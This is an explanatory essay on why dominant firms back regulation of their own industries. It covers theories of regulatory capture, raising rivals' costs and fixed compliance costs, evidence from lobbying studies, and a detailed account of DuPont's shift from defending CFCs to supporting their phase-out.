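# Why Dominant Firms Support Regulation of Their Own Industry, from DuPont to Frontier AI Developers

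## What it means for a firm to support regulation

A dominant firm has a large enough share of a market, alone or as one of a few, that its conduct and political position shape the whole industry. Such firms usually resist rules that would bind them, but some have accepted such rules, asked for them or even helped write them. DuPont, the largest maker of refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, came to support phasing them out. Philip Morris, the leading American cigarette company, backed federal regulation of tobacco. Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that train the most capable AI models have called on governments to regulate AI.

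Firms sometimes ask for regulation that will cost them money. In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a bill, known as Waxman-Markey, to cap national greenhouse-gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Alcoa, an aluminum producer, was among the bill's most vocal supporters. Energy makes up about a fifth of the cost of producing aluminum, and Alcoa could not pass higher energy costs on to its customers because a world market sets the price. Foreign producers, who already supplied around 60 percent of the primary aluminum that Americans used, would not have been subject to the law. In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard (2020) starts from cases like this one and asks why any firm would lobby for such a bill.

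Regulators had seen this much earlier. The economist Bruce Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and expected to find officials who knew no economics and companies grateful for relief. But Yandle (1983) recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that industry representatives "were not always opposed to the costly rules", and that a few feared the council would get rid of the rules.

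### Four things called support

People use the word "support" for at least four different acts, and they are not equally good evidence of what a firm wants.

A company endorses regulation in principle when its executives say that government should regulate the industry but do not commit to a specific bill. This usually carries little risk, and it can even be a way of stalling. *How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023) notes that a firm may propose a policy precisely because it has no chance of adoption. Still, endorsement carries some risk. *Breaking ranks* (Drahos, 2025) examined the positions that oil and gas companies took on federal methane rules between 2014 and 2021, and found executives worried about what Drahos calls precipitation risk, the danger that speaking up for regulation, or failing to oppose it hard enough, helps to bring about a rule that hurts the company.

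Accepting a rule that is coming anyway is different from supporting it, but observers can easily confuse the two, as they did with Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older people. By the start of 1965, the year Congress passed Medicare, almost everyone in Washington expected it to pass. The Republican congressman John Byrnes later said that "the truck was on the road and it was all gassed up". State manufacturers' associations sent Congress a joint statement that asked for changes to particular provisions but did not object to the program itself. The political scientist Peter Swenson took this as a sign that manufacturers did not much mind Medicare. But Broockman (2019), in *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, found that one signatory, the Illinois Manufacturers' Association, had called Medicare "socialistic legislation" and opposed it in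 any form in January 1964, before passage looked certain. One association's position does not establish what the others thought, but it shows that a group can issue a mild statement about a bill near passage even when it would much rather have no bill.

Seeking a particular rule means working to get it adopted when it might otherwise fail. Xcel Energy, the largest electricity provider in Colorado, opposed a renewable energy standard that the state's voters approved in 2004. It then found that it could comply easily and that the standard burdened its main competitors more. By 2007, in Kennard's account, it had joined the campaign for a stricter standard.

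In *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, Korpi (2006) distinguishes three positions that employers take on social insurance. Protagonists put a proposal on the agenda, consenters accept it later, and antagonists oppose it to the end. Only the protagonists' conduct is good evidence that they wanted the measure for itself. Consenters may fear what voters will do if the proposal fails, or they may have won enough changes to live with it. The order in which the parties entered the debate therefore helps to distinguish firms that sought regulation from those that accepted it, and it is usually on the public record. A firm's position can also change, as Xcel's did when it was an antagonist in one round and campaigned for more regulation in the next.

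A firm can help shape the text of a rule while holding any of these positions, including opposition. Alcoa was a founding member of the US Climate Action Partnership, along with BP, Duke Energy and Caterpillar. The partnership published draft legislation, and the Waxman-Markey bill followed it closely. Firms can also shape a rule without drafting it. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of American health and safety standards, traces how companies obtained stricter standards on their own products by choosing what scientific information to give regulators. Once a rule looks inevitable, according to Drahos, a firm has reason to declare support just to gain access to the officials settling the details. Helping to shape a rule is therefore weak evidence that the firm wanted one at all. A text that suits the firm also doesn't prove that the firm shaped it. *Business Power and Social Policy*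 (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) criticizes inferring influence from a match between what business wanted and what the legislature did.

### The expected alternative

All four acts are hard to interpret without knowing the firm's expected alternative, meaning what it thought would happen if the rule was not adopted. That alternative could still include regulation.

Suppose a company makes half the gas heaters sold in a country. After several deaths, legislators propose requiring an automatic shut-off valve, which would cost the company $10 million a year. Its support for the valve would look generous if the only alternative were no rule, but some legislators would prefer to ban indoor gas heaters, which would cost it $60 million a year. The company's managers believe that passing the valve rule would end talk of a ban. If the valve rule fails, they see a one-in-three chance of a ban and otherwise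 expect no new rule. The expected cost of failure is then a third of $60 million, or $20 million a year. That is $10 million more than the valve would cost, so the company gains by supporting the valve rule.

The break-even point is a one-in-six chance of a ban, because a sixth of $60 million is the $10 million that the valve costs. If the managers put the chance at one in ten, the expected cost of a ban falls to $6 million and the company should oppose the valve. The two cases differ only in the managers' forecast, since the heaters, the deaths and everyone's moral views are the same in both.

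Outsiders cannot see that forecast and have to infer it. Broockman advises tracking how a group's stated position changes as its political situation changes, and the Illinois testimony makes this possible. Vormedal and Meckling turn the same idea into a table with a firm's interests on one axis and the political climate on the other.

| | Politics lean against the rule | Politics lean toward the rule |
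|---|---|---|
| The rule runs against the firm's interests | Opposition | Strategic support |
| The rule serves the firm's interests | Non-participation | Sincere support |

The heater company's support is strategic. It would prefer no rule, but it backs the valve because the political climate now favors regulation. Vormedal and Meckling expect strategic support to be weak and to turn back into opposition when the threat of regulation passes, whereas sincere support should last. They call support sincere when a firm's stated position matches its economic interest, whether or not the firm has any moral concern. Xcel's support for the 2007 standard was sincere in this sense because the standard was good for Xcel.

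Drahos makes two amendments. First, a firm may truly want a rule that costs it money, if the cost is low and the gain to its reputation is high enough. Second, a firm may privately favor a rule but oppose it in public, because it needs its trade association's help on other issues and does not want to break with it. A firm's silence or opposition, like its support, may therefore not reflect what it wants.

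### Terms for the cases

An incumbent is a firm already in the market. A barrier to entry is a cost or condition that newcomers must meet and that protects incumbents. If every heater design needs a $5 million certification test, the expense is minor for a company that sells millions of heaters but may keep a start-up out of the market. Some rules go further and hold new facilities to stricter standards than existing ones. The US Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 and 1990 set far more lenient sulfur dioxide requirements for existing power plants, which Vormedal and Meckling count as one reason many coal-burning utilities came to favor extending the law.

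Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and the people harmed usually enforce it through lawsuits. It matters to the politics of regulation because a statute can change what those people can win, for instance by barring certain suits against companies that meet an official standard.

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. States can still impose stricter rules if Congress sets only a minimum standard, but not if it also sets a maximum. A company can therefore support a federal rule mainly because of its effect on state rules, and can value two bills with identical safety requirements very differently if only one of them preempts state law.

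When a dominant firm supports regulation, the term critics use most readily is regulatory capture, which means that the making or enforcement of regulation is steered toward the industry's interest and away from the public's. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard of proof. They argue that anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that others could dispute, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to cause a good part of it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, since the benefit may be an accident or a by-product of a rule that serves the public.

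Scholars have for decades quoted an 1892 letter by the corporate lawyer Richard Olney as proof of regulatory capture. Olney, who soon afterward became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would grow friendlier to the railroads with age. The wise course, he advised, was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". The letter is strong evidence of why a railroad might accept regulation, but weak evidence that the commission served the railroads, because, as Carpenter and Moss point out, it records only the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter.

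### Imposed or obtained

Disputes over particular cases draw on two general views of where regulation comes from. On the public-interest view, governments regulate because markets fail in ways that hurt people. A factory does not pay for the illness its smoke causes, so the state makes it cut the smoke. Industry bears the burden, and its consent is welcome but not necessary. On the private-interest view, the demand for regulation comes from industry itself. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, allowed that regulation may be "thrust upon" an industry, but held that as a rule the industry acquires it for its own benefit.

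The two views often predict the same visible facts, which is why the argument has lasted. For example, the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large textile firms, having paid to comply with American limits on cotton dust in mills, no longer pressed for changes to the standard. He presumed that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the firms' behavior could equally reflect inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or broad public approval of the rule. A firm's gains from a rule already in effect are therefore weak evidence that it wanted the rule beforehand.

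### Five motives

At least five motives can lead a dominant firm to support a rule. It may want to exclude competitors. According to a ProMarket article, the cost of compliance may force the least profitable firms to close, and a large survivor can gain more by taking over their customers than it spends on complying. A firm may also have a replacement to sell, as DuPont did when governments moved to restrict its refrigerants. It may hope that a rule will limit its liability. It may want to head off stricter rules. In the 1990s, European makers of PVC plastic lobbied for a program of self-regulation while the European Commission and Parliament were calling for drastic cuts in the industry's use of heavy-metal stabilizers. Finally, the firm's leaders may be concerned about the harm its products do.

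Concern about harm is the hardest of these to establish, partly because executives who are protecting their industry's reputation can say the same things in public as executives who are worried about harm. Some of the oil and gas companies that Drahos studied wanted government to regulate methane because the worst polluters were damaging the whole industry's reputation, and they believed a better one would help them raise capital and recruit staff.

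The motives can coexist, even in one firm over one rule. In the heater company, the engineers may want the valve because people have died, the lawyers because it will help in court, and the sales department because a cheap foreign rival cannot fit one. Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" describes a similar alliance between separate groups. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support the same laws because they sell alcohol when the bars are shut. When several motives lead to the same position, asking which would have been enough alone is more useful than looking for the single real one.

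A rule can be good even when its supporters are self-interested. When Germany required catalytic converters in the 1980s, German carmakers lobbied for emission limits across Europe so that their rivals would bear the same cost. Such limits restrain pollution whatever the carmakers' motives. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, an industry's influence reduces the benefit of a rule but leaves the public better off than with no rule. That can hold even where officials acted wholly in the industry's service. Wansley (2019) argues that capture can be a virtue. He proposes legislation for cases where powerful interests block a justified regulation. It would strengthen groups who stand to profit from the regulation, so that somebody with money at stake will defend it. Conversely, managers who are sincerely worried about a danger can still ask for a rule that does little to reduce it.

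## Rules that burden competitors more than the leader

Well before Stigler took up the subject in 1971, political scientists and historians had described agencies that served the industries they regulated. Stigler explained why an industry would want regulation and how it could get it. His argument starts from the state's legal power to coerce, which companies lack. The state can tax, and it can forbid one business to do what it lets another do. An industry that can steer this power can raise its profits.

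According to Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Stigler listed four things that industries seek: subsidies, control over the entry of competitors, rules that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and fixed prices. He thought businesses would usually prefer control over entry to a subsidy, because they would have to share the subsidy with newcomers. Rasmusen and Zupan (1991), in *Extending the economic theory of regulation to the form of policy*, give an example. A company without competitors makes a product for $2 a unit and does best by selling two units at $6 each, for a profit of $8. If ten competitors enter, the price falls to $2 and the profit disappears. A subsidy of $1 a unit does not restore the profit, because competition pushes the price down to $1. A rule that keeps the ten competitors out preserves the $8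 profit.

In Stigler's account, legislators accept such rules because a small price increase costs each consumer too little to make the rule worth studying, while a few producers may each gain millions. Those producers can organize easily, and they reward politicians with contributions, fund-raising and jobs.

Stigler's own evidence was thin. He found that in the 1930s, states where railroads hauled freight shorter distances, and so competed more directly with trucks, set tighter limits on truck weights. He took this as a sign of the railroads' influence. But Carrigan and Coglianese offer another explanation, which they credit to the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Railroads haul freight farther in thinly populated states, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits.

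Stigler also wrote mainly about what an industry as a whole would want. Every firm already in a market can benefit from keeping newcomers out. That focus makes it harder to explain why a dominant firm and its smaller competitors would take opposite sides on a rule that imposes costs on all of them.

### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows how a firm can profit from a measure that raises its competitors' costs, even if its own costs rise too. The paper compares this with predatory pricing, in which a dominant firm cuts its prices to drive competitors out. Predatory pricing is expensive for a large firm, which loses money on more sales than its smaller competitors do and recovers the loss only if they leave the market. Higher costs lead a competitor to cut its output right away, even if it stays in business, and the dominant firm can then raise its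 price or sell more.

Regulation is one of several ways a dominant firm can burden its competitors more than itself. It can also sign exclusive contracts with distributors, or agree to an industry-wide wage that hurts competitors who use more labor. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li 2024) recounts how the radio company RCA obtained heavy restrictions on FM in the 1930s. RCA told the Federal Communications Commission that the new technology would interfere with existing AM stations and with television, which was still being developed. The restrictions delayed FM's spread by well over a decade, and RCA reaped the benefit when FM finally arrived. Callander and Li argue that a regulator could listen to the incumbent in such a case without having been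 captured. Entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves their technology, so they will recommend approval even if it is harmful, and the regulator learns little from them. The incumbent already does well, so it would recommend a change only if the change was a success.

Most rules do cost the leader something. Salop and Scheffman's condition is that the leader gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the leader's own average cost, at the quantity the leader was already selling. In simplified notation, their formula for the price rise is:

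price rise = rivals' added cost per unit ÷ (1 + *d* / (*s* × *r*))

Here *s* is the rivals' combined share of the market. The other two terms are elasticities. When the price rises 1 percent, buyers cut their purchases by *d* percent and rivals expand their output by *r* percent. If the rivals hold half the market, *d* is 0.5 and *r* is 1, the price rises by half of what the rule adds to the rivals' costs, so a rule that costs them $10 a unit raises the price by $5. The leader gains if the rule raises its own average cost by $3, and loses if the rule raises it by $10.

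When buyers can easily get the product elsewhere, *d* is very large and the price barely moves. Alcoa sold aluminum at a world price, so on this reasoning it had little to gain from higher costs at its American competitors. The price also moves little when *s* is small, since competitors with a tiny share of the market cannot affect the price much by producing less.

*A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) proposed a test that can rule out exclusion as the reason a firm supported a rule. A rule fails the test if it could not plausibly have raised rivals' costs and increased the firm's profit. Passing the test would not prove that exclusion was the aim, and the paper added that there had been very little empirical testing.

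### Fixed costs and per-unit costs

The formula covers costs that grow with output, such as a more expensive ingredient or a tax on each item sold. When a rule raises every firm's cost per unit by the same amount, the price usually rises by less than that amount and the leader loses. But many compliance costs hardly depend on output. A company pays roughly the same to run a safety test, file an annual report or employ a compliance lawyer whether it sells a thousand units or a million.

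Suppose a leader earns $100 million a year and five rivals earn $5 million each. A new rule requires testing and reporting that cost every firm $6 million a year. Each rival would lose $1 million a year, so all five leave the market. The leader comes out ahead if it captures more than $6 million, or 24 percent, of the $25 million they had been earning. If it captures half, its earnings rise to $106.5 million.

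Now suppose the cost depends on sales. The leader sells 20 million units and each rival sells 1 million, all at a profit of $5 a unit, and the rule adds 30 cents to the cost of each unit. The leader again pays $6 million, but each rival pays only $300,000, still earns $4.7 million and stays in the market. Unless the leader can pass the cost on to its customers, it loses $6 million without driving out any rivals.

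Whether a fixed-cost rule benefits the leader depends on its details. If the rule costs $4 million instead of $6 million, the rivals still make $1 million each and stay in business, and the leader is $4 million worse off, so it would prefer the more expensive rule. An exemption for small firms, like the revenue or computing power thresholds in some AI bills, removes the gain because only the leader pays. And if the rivals had been earning only $1 million each, the leader could take over all their business and still not recover its $6 million. Even a rule that drives out no rivals can help the leader as a barrier to entry.

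A firm need not be larger or more efficient than its rivals to profit in this way. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that a firm can gain by raising everyone's fixed costs, even if its own rise as much as its rivals' or more, as long as a rival leaves and it stays. For example, three identical firms might each earn $9 million a year before fixed costs of $8 million, leaving $1 million each. With only two firms, each would earn $16 million before fixed costs, because each would have a larger share of sales and they would compete less on price. A rule that raised each firm's fixed costs to $9 million would leave all three with no profit. One would leave, and the other two would earn $7 million each, while their customers paid higher prices. In most standard models of competition among a few firms, each departure is worth more to the survivors than the one before.

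### Firm size and support for regulation

If this reasoning is right, large firms should support costly rules more often than small ones do. *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2026) tests this prediction on American companies, starting from a model of an industry whose firms differ in productivity. In an earlier draft's version of the model (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024), a rule that raises fixed costs drives out the least productive firms and increases the profits of the most productive. A uniform per-unit cost leaves profits unchanged because prices adjust to offset it, so no firm has a reason to lobby for it.

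The researchers' main difficulty was finding out which side companies were on. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies and their lobbyists must report what they lobbied about, but they do not have to state their position. Searching the reports for words like "support" or "opposition" gives wrong answers. One company reported supporting a Senate resolution that disapproved of the Environmental Protection Agency's findings on greenhouse gases, which means it opposed regulation. Other reports contain the word "opposition" only because it appears in the title of a bill.

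Macedoni and Weinberger classified a sample of reports by hand and used it to train a machine-learning program, which sorted the rest. In an article about the study, they write that they analyzed more than 20,000 reports that mention specific regulatory costs, and that the program was 86 to 87 percent accurate. They then matched the reports to the companies' financial records.

In the study, larger companies were more likely to support restrictive rules. Among companies with similar amounts of capital, those at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support them than those at the 25th. The pattern also held when size was measured by employment or market share. It was strongest in concentrated industries such as beverages and tobacco, and in industries such as pharmaceuticals and toys, where most compliance costs are fixed. The theory predicts both results, because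 a leader gains more from a competitor's exit when there are few competitors, and fixed costs cause the exit.

Among companies of similar size, those with large physical investments, heavy debt and equipment that they could not easily put to other uses tended to oppose regulation. Macedoni and Weinberger give the example of a chemical plant with billions of dollars in specialized equipment, which might need rebuilding to meet a new standard. A technology company whose main asset is intellectual property can adapt more cheaply. A dominant firm's size can therefore give it a reason to support regulation while its capital gives it a reason to oppose it.

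Macedoni and Weinberger also tested three other reasons why large firms might support regulation. These firms may lobby for a rule to shape it, want to signal that their products are reliable, or want to protect their reputation. The tests used data on lobbying expenditure, research spending, and ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct. Each factor was sometimes associated with greater support, but the relationship between firm size and support remained just as strong after accounting for all three.

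These tests leave out some of the most plausible alternative explanations. Lobbying reports do not show what regulation a company expects if the rules it supports fail, and large companies may face a greater threat of strict regulation than small ones. If so, they would support moderate rules more often even if no competitor left the market. The tests also leave out liability, and a rating of a company's conduct is a poor measure of whether its managers worry about harm. The study's correlation between size and support fits the exclusion theory, but it does not show that large firms support rules because they expect competitors to leave.

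In the 2024 draft's main estimates, a company with ten times the sales of another was only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules. The later figure of 12 points comes from a different set of reports and holds capital constant, which strengthens the relationship, so the two are not directly comparable. But a gap this large is another reason for caution about the size of the effect, because it suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on the choice of reports and controls.

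The draft's data also included few opponents. Among reports that took a clear position, the program classified about 97 percent as supporting stricter rules, while Macedoni and Weinberger classified 79 percent that way in the set they read by hand. With so few opponents, a modest number of errors could affect the results if the program misread small companies' reports more often than large companies' reports. They later checked a separate sample by hand and found no sign of systematic bias.

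Some of this support may have little to do with new burdens. The draft counted a company that resisted the weakening of an existing rule as a supporter, so the total may include firms defending rules they had already paid to meet. Copyright was one of the topics, and a company may want strict copyright rules because they protect its own property. Companies also write the descriptions, and may be readier to put support on record than opposition. The draft lists ExxonMobil as a supporter of stricter rules in every case where its position could be determined. The sample contains only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out the small private firms that a fixed cost would hurt most.

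### Who has gained from past rules

Earlier researchers examined which companies gained from a rule, regardless of the position those companies had taken on it. In *Predation through Regulation*, Bartel and Thomas (1985) studied American workplace safety and pollution rules and found that large, unionized firms in the northern "Frostbelt" states gained wealth at the expense of small, nonunion firms in the southern "Sunbelt".

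Bartel and Thomas distinguish two ways a rule can burden some firms more than others. Complying with it may cost one firm more than another, even when officials enforce it equally. Officials may also enforce the same rule more vigorously against some firms, and earlier research had found that enforcement varied with a firm's size, region and union membership. Either way, a firm's advantage over its competitors can be worth more than its own compliance costs, and its workers may share in the gain.

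More recent work has looked for the effect across the whole economy. *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla 2023) used machine learning to estimate compliance costs from regulatory documents. According to a post of the same name on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, it found that rising regulatory costs account for over 30 percent of the increase in American firms' market power since the 1990s. Macedoni and Weinberger found that more businesses closed in industries where regulation was increasing, and that small firms accounted for the entire difference. They caution that this does not prove that regulation caused the closures.

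### Why many leaders still object

Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory in the 1970s, writes in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) that industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation. They resisted the consumer laws of the early twentieth century, the labor laws of the 1930s, and the environmental and safety laws of the 1970s. If costly rules were generally good for dominant firms, one would expect those firms to ask for them all the time. Once a rule is in place, industries usually have a large say in how it works. On this view, Stigler's theory is better at explaining how agencies behave than why legislatures create them.

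Peltzman argues that companies invest in learning to deal with existing institutions, and a new law makes some of that knowledge worthless. They may therefore prefer a familiar arrangement to one that would in theory be more profitable. Peltzman saw this in 1970 and 1971 on a White House committee considering whether to deregulate freight transportation. Truckers and their union lobbied hard to keep the existing rules, which protected them from competition. The railroads and the companies that shipped goods stood to gain from deregulation but did little to push for it. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the committee to drop the idea, and it did. As president, Ford revived the plan in 1975, and within five years Congress had enacted everything on the committee's list.

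The leader in the $6 million example may have further reasons to object. It is certain to pay the $6 million, but it gains only if rivals leave and their customers then choose it over some other firm. A rival may find a cheaper way to comply, or a larger company may buy the rival and pay its compliance costs. If there are two or three leading firms, each pays the full cost but they split the captured business. A leader with expensive equipment to replace may also face a much larger bill than its rivals. Exclusion is a plausible motive only where the leader can easily absorb the cost and has good reason to expect that some competitors cannot, as critics argued was the case with Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law.

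### Rules that open markets

Regulation can also make it easier to compete with a leader. In Macedoni and Weinberger's model, the sides reverse when a rule lowers fixed costs, with small firms lobbying for it and large firms lobbying against it. A common technical standard could lower a newcomer's fixed costs if it let the newcomer's product work with everyone else's equipment, so that the newcomer did not have to build a whole system. A public safety certificate might do the same for an unknown company that would otherwise need years to earn customers' trust, but an expensive test would make it harder to compete.

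Governments sometimes favor smaller competitors outright. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the US government controlled the price of domestic crude oil and ran a program to allocate it among refiners. Rasmusen and Zupan note that the program helped small refiners more than large ones by giving them easier access to the cheaper oil.

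## Selling the replacement: DuPont and the phase-out of CFCs

A dominant firm can also gain from a rule against one of its own products if customers must then buy a more profitable replacement from it. DuPont's support for restricting chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, is the usual example. The company defended these chemicals for more than ten years, endorsed international limits on them in 1986, and announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. Historians still disagree about how much the prospect of selling substitutes influenced its change of position.

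CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Researchers at General Motors identified them as refrigerants in 1928, and they seemed ideal because they do not burn and are barely toxic. General Motors and DuPont set up a joint company to make them under the trade name Freon. Manufacturers later used them to propel the contents of spray cans, blow insulating foam and clean circuit boards. In the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

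In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. Sunlight there breaks them apart and frees their chlorine, which converts ozone into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Stratospheric ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage crops and cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

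### A decade of resistance

DuPont answered that the theory was unproven and that the government could safely wait two or three years for more research, which the company helped to fund. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. But according to a campaign fact sheet titled *Du Pont*, the company also promised in a June 1975 *New York Times* advertisement that if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". The promise committed DuPont to little at the time, because the company could decide for itself which evidence was reputable.

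Consumer companies were the first to move away from CFCs. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would remove them from its sprays, and other large firms followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Almost every American company had already switched by the time federal agencies banned nonessential aerosol uses in 1978, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). At that point, nobody had observed any loss of ozone, and the case against CFCs still rested on chemical theory and computer models.

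After losing the aerosol market, American producers could make far more CFCs than customers wanted, so inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for more than ten years. DuPont cut its manufacturing costs, but not by enough to restore its profits. Most European governments declined to follow the American ban, and producers such as ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the ban.

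DuPont was more accommodating about other environmental laws. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became chairman in 1974, thought the chemical industry's habit of fighting every bill was counterproductive. In 1976 he assigned a senior executive, Richard Heckert, to work with Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on drafts of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which gave the agency power to make companies test chemicals at their own expense. Shapiro later called the result "a lot better than it would have been" if the industry had fought it to the end, which suggests that DuPont was trying to improve a law it expected to pass anyway. In 1980 DuPont went further and broke with its trade association to endorse a version of the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites.

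DuPont did not extend this approach to CFCs. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to restrict non-aerosol uses of the chemicals and eventually ban them, the company helped found a lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist this.

By then the company had spent some $70 million looking for substitutes, according to Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. The most promising were two families of chemicals similar to CFCs. HCFCs contain hydrogen, which makes most of each release break down before it reaches the stratosphere, and HFCs contain no chlorine. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, explained in a reply published by Grist (2011) that DuPont reported in 1979 that substitutes were possible in principle but would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten more years of work. The pressure then eased, as the Reagan administration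 had little interest in new limits and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss from about 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont and the other producers dropped their research on substitutes.

### The change of position in 1986

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring. No model had predicted a loss so fast or so large, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were to blame. But the idea of a hole in the ozone layer alarmed the public more than forecasts of gradual thinning had. By the middle of 1986 environmental groups were demanding immediate cuts, and EPA officials said that CFC production would have to fall by 85 percent to stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere.

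That June, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began their own review. CFC use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had grown enough to offset the decline in aerosols, and they expected growth of several percent a year to continue indefinitely. Nearly every scenario they modeled ended in significant ozone loss. They concluded that producers should hold output at its existing level, and senior management agreed. Steed also wanted a change of policy because he and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

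In September 1986, DuPont announced that it now supported an international agreement to limit worldwide emissions of CFCs. The statement was signed by Joseph Glas, the head of its Freon division. DuPont still saw no immediate hazard, and pointed out that twenty years of measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone. But it argued that scientists could not yet tell how much growth in emissions would be safe. DuPont added that neither the market nor regulation had given companies a reason to bring substitutes to market, and that with the right incentives they could do so in about five years.

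The estimate did not reflect any new discovery. According to Parson, DuPont had done no further research since 1980 and told an EPA workshop in mid-1986 exactly what it had reported in 1979. Most people in 1979 had concluded from this that substitutes were a long way off. This time, environmental groups and EPA officials presented it as an admission that substitutes were feasible, at a price and after several years of work.

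### Why a restriction could pay

By the mid-1980s CFCs were a commodity. Several companies made identical chemicals, the industry had too many plants, and large customers could insist on discounts. Substitutes looked like a much better business. They were harder to make, each needed new plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and only a few large chemical companies had the money and skill to develop them. Maxwell and Briscoe report that producers expected to sell them for five to ten times the price of the two most common CFCs. Part of the increase reflected higher production costs, which an expert team convened by the EPA estimated in 1987 at three to five times those of CFCs, according to Andersen and colleagues. If both forecasts were about right, much of the rest could be profit.

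Suppose a company sells 100 million kilograms of CFCs a year at $1.50 a kilogram, about the going price in 1987. At a profit of 5 cents a kilogram, it earns $5 million. A substitute might sell for $9 a kilogram and cost $8 to make, including the new plant. If the company sold only 30 million kilograms of the substitute a year, it would earn $30 million.

Customers would not make this switch voluntarily. A refrigerator that holds 200 grams of coolant would need 30 cents' worth of CFCs or $1.80 worth of the substitute. A manufacturer that makes a million refrigerators a year can therefore save $1.5 million by staying with CFCs, and it has no reason to give up that money while its competitors keep it. Heckert later said that substitutes had no chance against CFCs in an open market because they were more expensive. A legal limit on CFCs solves the problem for the chemical company by making every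 manufacturer switch. Since the extra $1.50 hardly affects the price of a refrigerator, manufacturers have little reason to fight the limit hard, as long as they have time to redesign their products and can keep existing machines running.

Even a limit short of a ban could help DuPont. With supply fixed and demand growing steadily, the price of CFCs, a poorly performing product, would rise. Customers in growing markets would also realize that they might not be able to get CFCs in future, which would make them readier to pay for a substitute. Smaller producers, especially in developing countries, would find it hard to follow DuPont into the new chemicals, so the limit would also raise rivals' costs, although DuPont would gain mainly from selling the substitutes.

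DuPont needed the limit to be international because another purely American restriction might have shifted more of the world market to European producers, as the aerosol ban had done. Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont's support for a treaty depended on assurances from American officials that its terms would not give the Europeans an advantage. They add that DuPont preferred a treaty weakened by compromise to a faster phase-out under American law.

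### From a limit to a phase-out

In September 1987, 24 nations and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, to keep production from moving there.

DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol but objected to its main requirement, a 50 percent cut. It favored a transition over twenty to thirty years, while the EPA wanted ten. In public it maintained that the science justified a limit on production but not an immediate reduction. Parson recalls that DuPont and other American firms "screamed bloody murder" during the negotiations because they had accepted something like a freeze and now faced a much larger demand. They felt that governments were punishing them for conceding anything.

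The company was still defending CFCs on March 4, 1988, when Heckert, by then chairman, wrote to US senators. The letter, which the fact sheet *Du Pont* quotes, repeated the 1975 promise but said the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On March 15 an international scientific group, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone had already declined by 1.7 to 3 percent over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland, who had been the panel's only member from industry, and Steed told the head of the Freon division that the ozone layer could not recover unless CFC production all but ended. On March 24 DuPont announced a complete phase-out.

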